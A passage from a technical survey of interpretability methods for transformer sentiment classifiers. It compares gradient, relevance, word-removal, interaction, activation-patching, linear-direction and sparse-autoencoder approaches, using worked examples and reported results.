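Gradient norm, gradient times input and both forms of LRP each need one forward and one backward pass. Arras and colleagues prove that gradient times input gives the same result as LRP when the software treats certain quantities as constants. Their implementation of AttnLRP ran nearly twice as fast on BERT-base as an existing toolbox. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a more general program, which applies LRP by going backwards through the operations that the software records for computing gradients.

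Integrated gradients need a backward pass for every step along the path, and Modarressi and colleagues used a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps. DecompX needs no backward pass, but for a 132-token review it carries 17,424 vectors through each layer instead of 132. Contrast-CAT can store its references in advance, but it has to test 30 sets of scores. Deleting every token in turn for each set would take up to 570 runs for a 19-token sentence. In practice, Contrast-CAT took 2.1 seconds per SST-2 text, compared with 22.7 for TIS.

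| Method | What a positive score means |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Nothing about direction |
| Gradient × input | The word raises the score if the current slope continues back to a zero embedding |
| Integrated gradients | The word raises the score relative to the baseline |
| LRP with constant attention, DecompX | What the word supplies raises the score, ignoring its effect on attention |
| AttnLRP | The same, with part of its effect on attention included |
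| Contrast-CAT | The word favours the label relative to the reference texts |

Signs are hard to test because nobody knows the correct sign for every word. Arras and colleagues tested them on a task in which a model chooses a singular or plural verb. They counted a sign as correct if it was positive for the verb's subject and not positive for any other word. On BERT-base, gradient times input gave the correct sign for 49.7% of tokens, AttnLRP for 37.6% and LRP with constant attention for 33.9%, while random scores gave it for 50%. They concluded that the test was flawed, since words other than the subject can also support the right verb form.

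A different test on the same task suggests that the sign of gradient times input has a drawback. Arras and colleagues checked whether either of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. On BERT-base, this was true 77.5% of the time for both gradient norm and AttnLRP, but only 29.2% of the time for gradient times input. The ranking of the methods also depends on the model. On a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, AttnLRP reached 88.4%, while gradient norm reached 28.3%, little better than random scores at 24.1%.

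For a one-layer classifier with only linear steps after attention, the sign of a contribution is exact, but it leaves out the word's effect on attention. Every further layer adds approximations. With 12 heads per layer, relevance passes through 72 softmax operations, 12 layer normalizations and 6 activation functions in six layers, and twice as many in twelve. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors can build up from layer to layer. Errors may also cancel, and none of these experiments measured how accurate the signs are at different depths. A score is more trustworthy when it is large and keeps its sign under several baselines, whether or not the method holds attention constant, than when it is small and changes sign, like the score for "plot".

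## Attributing a prediction by removing words

A more direct way to find out how a word affected a prediction is to remove it, run the classifier again and compare the scores. This requires only the model's outputs, so it works at any depth, even on a classifier available only through a web service. The results depend on which words are removed together and what replaces them.

### Leaving out one word at a time

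Leave-one-out scores the word at position $t$ by the difference between the output for the whole review $x$ and the output without that word:

$$\Delta_t=f(x)-f(x_{-t})$$

A review of $n$ words takes $n+1$ runs, which is 20 for the median SST-2 sentence and 133 for the median IMDb review.

The one-head classifier from earlier gave "The plot was terrible" a score of −0.61, with "terrible" contributing −0.60 and "The" contributing nothing. Deleting each word in turn and rescaling the attention on the others gives "The" the largest effect, +0.61, compared with −0.60 for "terrible", +0.07 for "was" and +0.06 for "plot".

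The reason is again that softmax shares out a deleted word's attention among the others. For a word with attention weight $\alpha_t$ and value effect $w_t$, this gives

$$\Delta_t=\frac{\alpha_t\,(w_t-f)}{1-\alpha_t}$$

"The" has a large effect because it keeps attention away from "terrible". The numerator is the derivative with respect to the word's raw attention score, so it measures the effect of slightly changing the attention to that word, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing all of it.

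Leave-one-out does badly when words are redundant. The same classifier gives "terrible terrible terrible" a score of −2. Deleting any one of the three words leaves that score unchanged, so each word gets an attribution of zero, even though nothing else in the text could have made the label negative.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many words at once. Lopardo and colleagues describe its standard procedure for a text with $d$ different words:

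1. Pick a number $s$ between 1 and $d$ at random, then pick $s$ words at random and replace every occurrence of them with [UNK], the token for unknown words.
2. Run the classifier on the altered text and record the output $y_i$.
3. Repeat this many times, often 5,000, and give each altered text a weight $\pi_i$ that is smaller the more words it has lost.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present.

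The last step solves

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i-\beta^{\top}z_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ has a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each missing one, plus a constant entry for the intercept. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients from becoming too large. The coefficient of a word is its score.

The altered texts lack about half of their words on average. LIME's scores therefore reflect how the classifier behaves on versions of the review with many words missing, although versions with fewer words removed get more weight. By default, a word that occurs twice gets a single score, so the two uses of "not" in "not a good film, not a bad one" would share one. The software has an option to score each occurrence separately.

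### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are words. If $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words. This is the average change in output when the word joins the words already present, over all the orders in which one could add the words to an empty text. The values always add up to the difference between the score of the full text and that of the empty text.

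Exact values take $2^n$ runs. Four words need only 16, but 30 need over a billion, and Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, give 30 as an example of a length that is already infeasible. The usual approximation, KernelSHAP, runs the classifier on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights each subset by

$$k(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

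and forces the model to match the output for the full and the empty text. With all subsets included, these weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. In a 19-word sentence, a subset that lacks one word has about 24,000 times the weight of a subset that lacks ten. By default, the SHAP library uses 2,048 subsets plus two per token, or about 2,300 runs for a typical IMDb review.

Because KernelSHAP samples subsets at random, two runs on the same review can rank the words differently. Zafar and colleagues found that removing whole sentences instead of tokens made the top-ranked parts vary less between runs. A ten-sentence review has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, so exact values are feasible. People also labelled texts more accurately when they saw highlighted sentences than highlighted words. But a sentence's score does not show which of its words mattered, and sentence scores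 are useless for SST-2, where each text is a single sentence or phrase.

### Four answers for one sentence

The table compares the methods on "The plot was terrible". All three removal methods delete words, and the empty text scores 0. The LIME column shows the result with unlimited samples, equal weights and no penalty on the coefficients.

| Word | Contribution | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley value |
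|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | +0.610 | +0.356 | +0.407 |
| plot | −0.010 | +0.057 | −0.005 | +0.051 |
| was | 0 | +0.068 | +0.037 | +0.095 |
| terrible | −0.600 | −0.596 | −1.207 | −1.163 |
| Sum | −0.610 | +0.139 | −0.820 | −0.610 |

Each of these columns correctly measures a different quantity. The contribution is the part of the score that came through a word's own value. Leave-one-out gives the change in the score when only that word is removed. LIME gives a word's typical effect across many shortened versions of the sentence, and the Shapley value is its share of the score when words are added in random order.

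"The" gets a positive Shapley value because it dilutes the effect of the words already present. Adding it first changes nothing. Adding it just after "terrible" raises the score from −2 to −0.75, and adding it last raises the score from −1.22 to −0.61. The average change over all 24 orders is +0.407. "Terrible" gets a Shapley value nearly twice its contribution, because the four values must add up to −0.61 and those of the other three words are positive.

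Only the contributions and Shapley values add up to the score. LIME's linear model, including its intercept of −0.145, predicts −0.965 for the full sentence, far from the actual score of −0.61. The leave-one-out effects add up to a positive number, although the sentence is negative.

Shapley values handle repetition better than leave-one-out, since they give each word in "terrible terrible terrible" a third of −2. Leemann and colleagues also computed them for their artificial texts that only repeat "perfect", where each occurrence should add 1.5 to the score. The values were about 1.5 at every length for a small fully connected network, but for BERT and GPT-2 they were too high on short texts and too low on long ones.

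### What to put in a word's place

Deleting a word moves all later words to new positions and can produce ungrammatical text such as "The was terrible". Replacing the word with [MASK] keeps the positions, but although this token appears in BERT's pre-training data, it is normally absent from the reviews used for fine-tuning. [UNK] also keeps the positions, but it rarely appears in BERT's input because the tokenizer splits rare words into pieces. GPT-2 has no [MASK] token because it was not trained to fill gaps.

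Replacing a word with [UNK] instead of deleting it can reverse the sign of its score. Suppose [UNK] has no value effect and attracts twice as much attention as "plot" or "was". Replacement then changes the leave-one-out effects of "plot" and "was" from +0.06 and +0.07 to about −0.06 each. "The" falls from +0.61 to +0.26, while "terrible" stays at −0.60.

The Shapley values also depend on the score of the empty text. If that score were 0.5 instead of 0, each of the four values would fall by 0.125, which would make those of "plot" and "was" negative. Masking every word does not avoid this choice, because the score of a text of 132 [MASK] tokens need not be neutral either.

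Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to treat a word as absent: inserting a fixed replacement, averaging over replacements drawn from other texts, or averaging only over replacements that fit the remaining words. For "The plot was …", the second option might insert "Wednesday", while the third would favour words like "thin" or "clever". The second and third give the same result only when the words in a text are statistically independent, which they are not in ordinary language.

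The third option keeps the text natural, but if the rest of a review is hostile, the likely replacements for "terrible" are also negative. Removing the word then changes little, so it gets a low score. With the other two options, the score may partly reflect how the classifier reacts to damaged text. This is a greater risk for LIME and KernelSHAP than for leave-one-out, because many of their texts are missing more than one word. Lopardo and colleagues point out that such sampling is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. For example, a dishonest developer could build a classifier that recognises texts full of [UNK] tokens and behaves differently on them.

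### A formula for LIME's scores

For their one-layer classifier, Lopardo and colleagues derive what LIME's scores approach as the number of samples grows. If word $j$ occurs once, at position $t$, its score is approximately

$$\beta_j\approx\frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Bigl(\alpha_t^{(i)}w_t^{(i)}-\alpha_{h,t}^{(i)}w_{h,t}^{(i)}\Bigr)$$

The first product is the word's contribution in head $i$. The second is the contribution [UNK] would make at the same position if it had replaced every word. LIME therefore compares the word with its replacement. If [UNK] would contribute −0.2 at that position, a word that contributes nothing gets a score of +0.3. A word that contributes about as much as [UNK] would gets a score near zero, so Lopardo and colleagues advise choosing the replacement's embedding carefully.

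The theorem applies to long reviews that consist of distinct words and fill only a small part of the positions available. In such reviews, no single word takes much of the attention, so removing one hardly affects the others. "The plot was terrible" is much too short to meet these conditions. If [UNK] contributes nothing, the formula gives "The" a score of zero, because it leaves out the dilution that gave the word +0.356 in the table.

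The factor of 3/2 cannot be right in every case the theorem covers. If every word and [UNK] get equal attention, the output is a plain sum over positions, and a linear regression recovers each term exactly, without multiplying it by 3/2. A common factor does not change the signs or the ranking of the words, so the comparison with [UNK] is still useful.

Lopardo and colleagues report that the predicted scores matched LIME's actual output very well on a negative review of 99 tokens, even though some of its words were repeated. Over the whole test set, the distance between the predicted and actual lists of scores averaged 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. This distance combines the errors for all the words in a review, so for a review with 71 distinct words, the average would correspond to an error of roughly 0.1 per word. How serious that is depends on how large the scores were.

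### When two words share an effect

The earlier two-head classifier gives "bad" a score of −1 and "not bad" a score of 0.3, while "not" alone scores 0. Leave-one-out gives "not" +1.3 and "bad" +0.3, so "bad" appears to be positive. The Shapley values are +0.65 for "not" and −0.35 for "bad", which have more natural signs and add up to 0.3. But one could equally well give "bad" the −1 it scores alone and "not" the remaining +1.3.

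The difficulty is that 1.3 points of the score exist only when both words are present. Researchers call this an interaction and define it for any set of words $S$ as

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(T)$$

The interaction between two words is the score with both words, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither. For "not bad" it is 0.3 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = 1.3. Shapley values split an interaction equally among its words, but a list with one score per word cannot show that there is an interaction.

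Words can also interact in larger groups. Shanto and colleagues found that classifiers often labelled reviews as negative when they contained phrases such as "not without its advantage". To process that phrase correctly, a model has to combine at least "not", "without" and "advantage".

For short texts, one can measure interactions between pairs of words directly by removing two words at a time. A 19-word sentence has 171 pairs, so running the model on the full text and then with each word and each pair removed takes 191 runs. But the number of groups grows quickly with group size, and a 132-word review has about 375,000 groups of three.

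### Finding interactions in a sentiment classifier

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions between words without testing every group of words. In its example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word one score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX identifies the double negative as a unit. Masking only "never" turns the sentiment score negative.

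SPEX writes the classifier's output for every possible masking of a review as a sum with one coefficient per group of words:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

This is a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs. It measures interactions on a different scale from $I(S)$. In "not bad", the pair's coefficient is 0.325, a quarter of its $I(S)$ of 1.3. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses masking patterns based on an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Each large coefficient then leaves a characteristic pattern of signs in the outputs, and SPEX uses this pattern to work out which words belong to the group. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the search.

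Kang and colleagues tested this on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier with 160 reviews, 20 from each length range. They replaced random sets of words with [UNK] and measured how much of the variation in the classifier's output each explanation predicted (R²). An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative R² is worse than always guessing the average. The method in the pairs column scores single words and all pairs of words, and it was too slow for long reviews.

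| Words in the review | LIME | KernelSHAP | Single words and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 32–63 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – | 0.82 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | 0.71 |

Adding pairs closes most of the gap between LIME and SPEX in short reviews, so larger groups seem to matter much less there. Kang and colleagues note that Shapley values are designed to add up to the score of the complete text, not to predict the scores of masked versions. KernelSHAP's poor results therefore do not mean that its values are wrong. The test texts also lacked about half their words, so the results reflect behaviour on masked text more than on ordinary reviews.

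SPEX needs many runs, about 21,500 for a 20-word sentence and 31,500 for a 132-word review. Its explanations are also long, averaging 209 coefficients for reviews of 16 to 31 words, many more than a reader can take in.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of words such as "never fails to" has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it, such as "never fails", usually do too. In 20 sentiment reviews, dropping one word from a top-ranked interaction gave another top-ranked interaction over 80% of the time. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX runs the classifier on randomly masked reviews, trains a set of trees to imitate its outputs, and reads the interactions off the trees.

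On IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX's explanations predicted DistilBERT's output better than a linear model with one score per word did. As Butler and colleagues added runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear model had stopped. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve ProxySPEX's accuracy.

### Do interactions grow with depth?

If deeper classifiers combined more words, explanations with one score per word would fit them less well. The clearest theoretical support comes from Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They study a simplified transformer that predicts a hidden token, uses the same attention weights for every text and squares its internal values between layers. With $n$ layers, it can capture interactions among up to

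$$2^{\,n-1}+1$$

tokens, including the hidden one. This gives 2, 3 and 5 tokens for one, two and three layers, and 33 for six. Rende and colleagues confirmed the pattern on artificial sequences with interactions among four tokens. One layer learned the best approximation based on pairs, two layers learned the best one based on triples, and three layers learned the full rule.

Real attention weights depend on the text, which changes the result. In a classifier with one layer and one head, deleting words from "The plot was terrible" gives an interaction of +0.23 among all four words. A shallow classifier can therefore have interactions of every order, although many of them may reflect dilution rather than anything like negation.

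The evidence from trained sentiment models is indirect. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) compared layers within several networks, including DistilBERT and BERT-base fine-tuned on SST-2. It found that linear classifiers trained on vectors from early layers had fewer interactions among many words than classifiers trained on vectors from later layers. This suggests that such interactions increase through each network's layers, but the last layer of a six-layer network may contain as many as the last layer of a twelve-layer one.

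*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that on SST-2 and two other datasets, BERT, DistilBERT and two other transformers all had strong interactions of low and very high order and weak ones in between. DistilBERT showed the same overall pattern as BERT despite having half as many layers.

Results for text generators are also evidence against a simple link with depth. Csordás and colleagues calculated a score that rises when a model relies more on its later layers, and found that it did not increase for harder maths problems or for questions that required combining more facts. Models may therefore not use extra layers to combine more pieces of information.

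No study here counted interactions in sentiment classifiers that differed only in depth. A simple test would be to fit LIME to a shallow and a deep classifier on the same masked reviews. The variation that LIME fails to predict comes from interactions, so a lower R² for the deep classifier would mean that interactions account for a larger share of the variation in its predictions.

### Choosing between removal and gradients

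Gradient methods are much faster than methods that remove words. Leemann and colleagues timed several methods, using 5,000 samples for LIME and KernelSHAP, and tested how well each ranked the words of IMDb reviews, with lower scores being better. The relevance method they tested was AttnLRP.

| Method | Seconds per text | Ranking score, BERT | Ranking score, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.611 | 0.493 |
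| Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.557 | 0.454 |
| AttnLRP | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.069 |
| LIME | 3.93 | 0.024 | 0.230 |
| KernelSHAP | 11.56 | 0.026 | 0.042 |

AttnLRP ranked BERT's words nearly as well as the removal methods and took much less time. The test changes which words are present, so it favors removal methods. LIME did much worse on GPT-2, which shows that a method that works on one model can do badly on another.

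Leemann and colleagues also removed up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in output. Their own method, which gives each word two scores, was the most accurate, with about 70% less error than the runner-up, AttnLRP. Their method took 3.77 seconds per text.

For an SST-2 sentence, leave-one-out is a good first choice because it takes only about 20 runs and is easy to understand. If the sentence contains a negation or a contrast, pairs of words are worth testing too. Shapley values suit reviews that make the same point several times, where removing any single word may have little effect on the prediction.

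For a long review, one can use AttnLRP to find perhaps ten candidate words, then remove them one at a time and in pairs, which takes 56 runs. This could miss words that AttnLRP ranks too low, so removing each sentence in turn is a useful check. When the weights are unavailable, one can only use removal, and it is best to repeat the analysis with a different replacement for the removed words and distrust any word whose attribution changes sign.

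## Finding sentiment inside the network

Researchers change the network's internal vectors and observe the output to investigate where in the network "not" reverses "good", and whether some internal quantity corresponds to sentiment. Attributions score the words of a review but do not show either of these.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a network into another. The usual procedure is:

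1. Choose two texts of the same length that differ in one respect, such as "The plot was terrible" and "The plot was wonderful".
2. Run the network on the first text and store its vectors at every layer and position.
3. Run it on the second text and record the score.
4. Run the second text again, but overwrite the vector at one layer and position with the stored one, and let the remaining layers continue from there.
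5. Record how far the score moves towards that of the first text, and repeat for other layers and positions.

The one-head classifier from earlier gives the first sentence a score of −0.61. If "wonderful" gets the same attention as "terrible" and has a value effect of +2, the second sentence scores +0.59. Patching individual positions adds little here because the classifier has only one layer. Before that layer, the vector at the fourth word is that word's embedding, so overwriting it is the same as swapping the words. After the layer, only the [CLS] vector affects the score, so overwriting it replaces the whole result.

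Suppose a four-layer classifier gives the same two scores. Its second layer copies one-third of the word's effect to [CLS], its third layer copies the rest, and its fourth does nothing. The table shows how much the second sentence's score changes with patching.

| Vector overwritten before | At the fourth word | At [CLS] |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | −1.20 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | −1.20 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
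| Layer 4 | 0 | −1.20 |

Patching all positions at once would give −1.20 in every row. At [CLS], the effect is largest just before layer 4, although that layer does nothing. The change in this effect from one row to the next correctly gives each layer's contribution, which is 0.40 for layer 2 and 0.80 for layer 3.

### GPT-2 layer by layer

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) patched all twelve layers of GPT-2, numbered 0 to 11. The model was not fine-tuned, so it did not output a sentiment label. Hatua instead read the label from a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the final layer's vectors. The probe was 95% accurate.

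The first tests swapped positive words for negative ones. Patching had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3, and it worked better at the sentiment word than at other words. In these layers, the effect varied between contexts by only 0.038 on average, compared with 0.356 in layers 4 to 11. Hatua concludes that the early layers detect sentiment words largely regardless of context.

Part of this result follows from the method. As in the middle column of the table, patching a word's position has the most effect before the network has moved the information elsewhere. The other words are the same in both sentences, so patching them early can change almost nothing. Patching a word in the lowest layer is nearly the same as swapping it, so the effect includes whatever the later layers do with the context. The low variation therefore doesn't show what the early layers do on their own.

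A second set of 8,000 sentence pairs covered negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other kinds of context. For example, "haunting" is praise for a horror film but not for a romantic comedy. Layers 9, 10 and 11 were the three strongest for 13 of the 15 context types, although Hatua had expected the middle layers to handle such cases. The pattern was clearly different only for the type that changed the film's genre, where layers 2, 3 and 4 were strongest.

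Yet Hatua also reports that seven types, including double negation, peaked in layers 0 to 2. A type cannot peak in one of those layers and have layers 9 to 11 as its three strongest if both results use the same measure, and Hatua does not explain the difference. The count of seven is also uncertain, because one type appears among both the early and the late peaks. The reported shares of 57% late and 43% early fit eight and six of the 14 types listed in the description of the data.

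Adding up the effects avoids this problem. Layers 8 to 11 account for 46% of the total, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. An equal division would give each group 33%, so the effects are moderately concentrated in the late layers, though the middle layers also contribute more than an equal share.

Reading the label from the final layer could produce much of that tilt. Overwriting the vector that the probe reads changes its answer completely, whichever layer computed the sentiment. In Hatua's data, the total effect rises steadily and is 6.7 times as large in layer 11 as in layer 0. A network that finished computing sentiment in its middle layers could show a similar rise, like the one in the [CLS] column of the table. If the probe had read layer 6, patching any later layer would have had no effect. Replacing the probe with a fine-tuned classifier would not remove this bias, because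 the classifier also reads its label from the last layer. Avoiding the bias requires measuring what each layer adds.

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*. In each layer, they replaced only the attention output, not the vector accumulated over all the layers so far, and they used GPT-2's own next-word probabilities instead of a probe. The strongest effects of negation were in layers 4 to 6, where Hatua found no peaks. But their sentences concern abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", and the result was not entirely stable. Switching off the most influential heads weakened the response to negation on their own sentences but slightly strengthened it on another dataset. The disagreement with Hatua may come from the sentences as well as the method.

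Language models may also process good and bad news at different depths. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, patched three language models with 16 to 36 layers, using prompts in which someone got into a PhD programme, was rejected, or merely received an email about it. The effect of bad news peaked 14–27% of the way through the network, and that of good news at 53–66%. However, the score compares ten positive words, such as "congratulations", with six others, five of them neutral, such as "okay" and "noted". It is therefore a better measure of how far the model is from congratulating someone than of negative sentiment, and the choice of words could partly explain the difference in depth.

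### A direction for sentiment

Because of residual connections, each layer adds to a running vector at every position. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, asked whether one direction in this vector represents sentiment. They gave GPT-2 and the Pythia language models short template reviews containing adjectives such as "incredible" or "horrible", and collected the vector $a_x$ at the adjective in each text $x$. The simplest of their methods subtracts the average for the negative texts $N$ from the average for the positive texts $P$:

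$$d=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}a_x-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}a_x$$

The dot product of $d$ with the vector at any position then gives a sentiment score for that position. Four other methods, including clustering without labels and a search for the direction that most changes the model's output, gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, their cosine similarities to one another ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 (1 means the same direction), while the similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02.

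The direction also shows how GPT-2 handles negation. In phrases such as "Don't doubt it", the vector at "doubt" starts negative and becomes positive after a few layers. Over 27 examples, 78–100% of the scores changed sign between the first and tenth layers, depending on the method. GPT-2 therefore seems to reverse a word's sentiment at the word's own position before passing the result on, which a one-layer classifier cannot do. The timing also fits the middle layers better than Hatua's late layers.

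Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction by taking pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment from the Stanford treebank and swapping only the part of the vector along $d$. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the direction found by searching for an effect on the output reversed 53.5% of the predictions. The direction from logistic regression reversed 16.8%, and a random one 0.6%. So directions that all track sentiment well can differ greatly in how much they affect the output. Directions found on the template reviews transferred best to real reviews near the middle layers of the network.

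They also removed the direction altogether. If $d$ has length 1, this means replacing each vector $x$ with

$$x-(x^{\top}d)\,d$$

The model then lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying treebank reviews. A model that started at 90% would fall to about 60%.

Removing the direction only at commas accounted for a 36% loss. The model apparently collects a clause's sentiment at its comma and reads it from there later. Tigges and colleagues found a similar process in nine attention heads of GPT-2 small. Some heads copied sentiment from the adjective and verb to the word "movie", and others read it from all three words to predict the next one. An attention map that highlights a comma or "movie" may therefore be faithful, even though readers would not call either one emotional. A one-layer model cannot work this way, because one layer has to write the summary before another can read it.

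In a one-layer classifier with only linear steps after attention, researchers can compute each head's exact sentiment direction from the weights that turn embeddings into value effects. In a deeper network, they have to estimate the direction from examples and test it by intervention.

Later work confirms the direction but finds that it captures only part of how models represent sentiment. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found that removing a similar axis from three large language models lowered their accuracy on SST-2, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that described the same events with different sentiment, tone and audience. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, changes in sentiment had a strong common direction, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.953, but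 stable differences linked to tone and audience remained after that direction was removed. Adding the part linked to tone changed the tone of Llama's writing without changing whether it was positive or negative. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extended the search to other emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

### Entangled neurons in a single layer

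Finding a direction this way requires knowing which concept to look for. An alternative is to inspect neurons, the individual numbers inside a feed-forward network, and see what activates each one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) on a one-layer text generator with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An annotator who did not know what was being scored could not even guess what the median neuron represented.

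Elhage and colleagues could write out in full the computation of one-layer transformers that had no feed-forward network. Adding a feed-forward network produces what Bricken and colleagues call the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". A one-layer sentiment classifier with a feed-forward network could also be hard to understand, although it needs to represent far fewer things than a text generator does.

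Their main explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons represent praise for the acting as (1, 0), praise for the plot as (0, 1) and sarcasm as (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron responds to praise for the acting and sarcasm, so its value alone does not show which is present.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It is a small separate network that rewrites a vector $x$ of neuron values as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$ that is never negative:

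$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x-b)+b_e\bigr)$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the directions, the matrix $W_e$, and the biases $b$ and $b_e$ to minimize the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero.

In the example, values of (0.71, 0.71) could mean sarcasm at strength 1 or both kinds of praise at strength 0.71 each. The strengths add up to 1 for sarcasm and 1.42 for praise, so the penalty is lower for sarcasm. If features are rare, one feature is usually a better guess than two. But a review that mildly praises both the acting and the plot would be wrongly described as sarcastic.

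Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion vectors from their one-layer model. The main autoencoder had 4,096 features, which were much easier to interpret than the neurons. The features, judged at different levels of activity, had a median score of 12, compared with 0 for the neurons, on a scale where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable". Unlike any single neuron, one feature responded mainly to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens where the feature was active.

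When the neuron values were replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the feed-forward network provides. With an autoencoder of 131,072 features, or 256 per neuron, it kept 94.5%. A fairly complete description of one layer may therefore need far more features than the layer has neurons.

Reducing the number of neurons is unlikely to separate the concepts. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common cases, each followed by a different word, and one neuron that is either on or off. If it is on only for the first case, the average loss is 0.82. If it is on for the first two, the loss is 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that mixes two cases over one that represents a single case. Sentiment classifiers usually train with the same kind of loss.

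A feature's effect is easier to work out in a one-layer model. Only linear steps and a rescaling follow the feed-forward network, so one can approximate the feature's effect on the output from the weights. In a deeper network, later layers may change or cancel that effect. A complete analysis would also need an autoencoder for every layer, which means twelve for BERT-base.

A feature that matches a concept is not necessarily something the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept parts of some autoencoders frozen at random values during training. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones at representing concepts such as sentiment with a single feature, and at changing the model's output when researchers edited their features. Neither test can therefore show that an autoencoder has found the network's real components.

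### Testing attributions to features

The attribution methods used to score words can also score autoencoder features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this for SST-2 sentences in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict sentiment from the features at the last token, then explained those predictions with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and two gradient methods.

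To test the scores, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. For the neural network, the three attribution methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The rankings also failed to predict the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

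In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed created 100 pairs of sentences by either adding a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then checked whether the attributions identified the features that had changed. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Sentiment added | Sentiment deleted |
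|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's preference moved the expected way | 70% | 77% |
| AUROC, SHAP for the sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| AUROC, SHAP averaged over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| AUROC, probe weights | 0.610 | 0.503 |

SHAP detected added sentiment well but mostly failed to locate deletions, even though GPT-2 usually responded to them. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion makes many features change slightly, so that none stands out. Another likely reason is that a feature that responded to the deleted word is inactive in the edited sentence, and inactive features tend to get small scores. To find out what a word did, it is probably better to explain the version of the sentence that contains it.

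The result for added sentiment is also weaker than it looks. The average over many sentences reached the same 0.792, even though it does not depend on the sentence being explained. The method may simply be giving high scores to features that often matter for sentiment, which are the most likely to change when someone adds a sentiment clause.

Because the attributions explain the probes and not GPT-2, which the interventions test, some of the disagreement may come from the probes rather than from SHAP. The probes were right only 74–76% of the time. The study also covers only one layer of one model, so it does not show whether feature attributions would be more faithful in a shallower network.

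### Networks trained to be explainable

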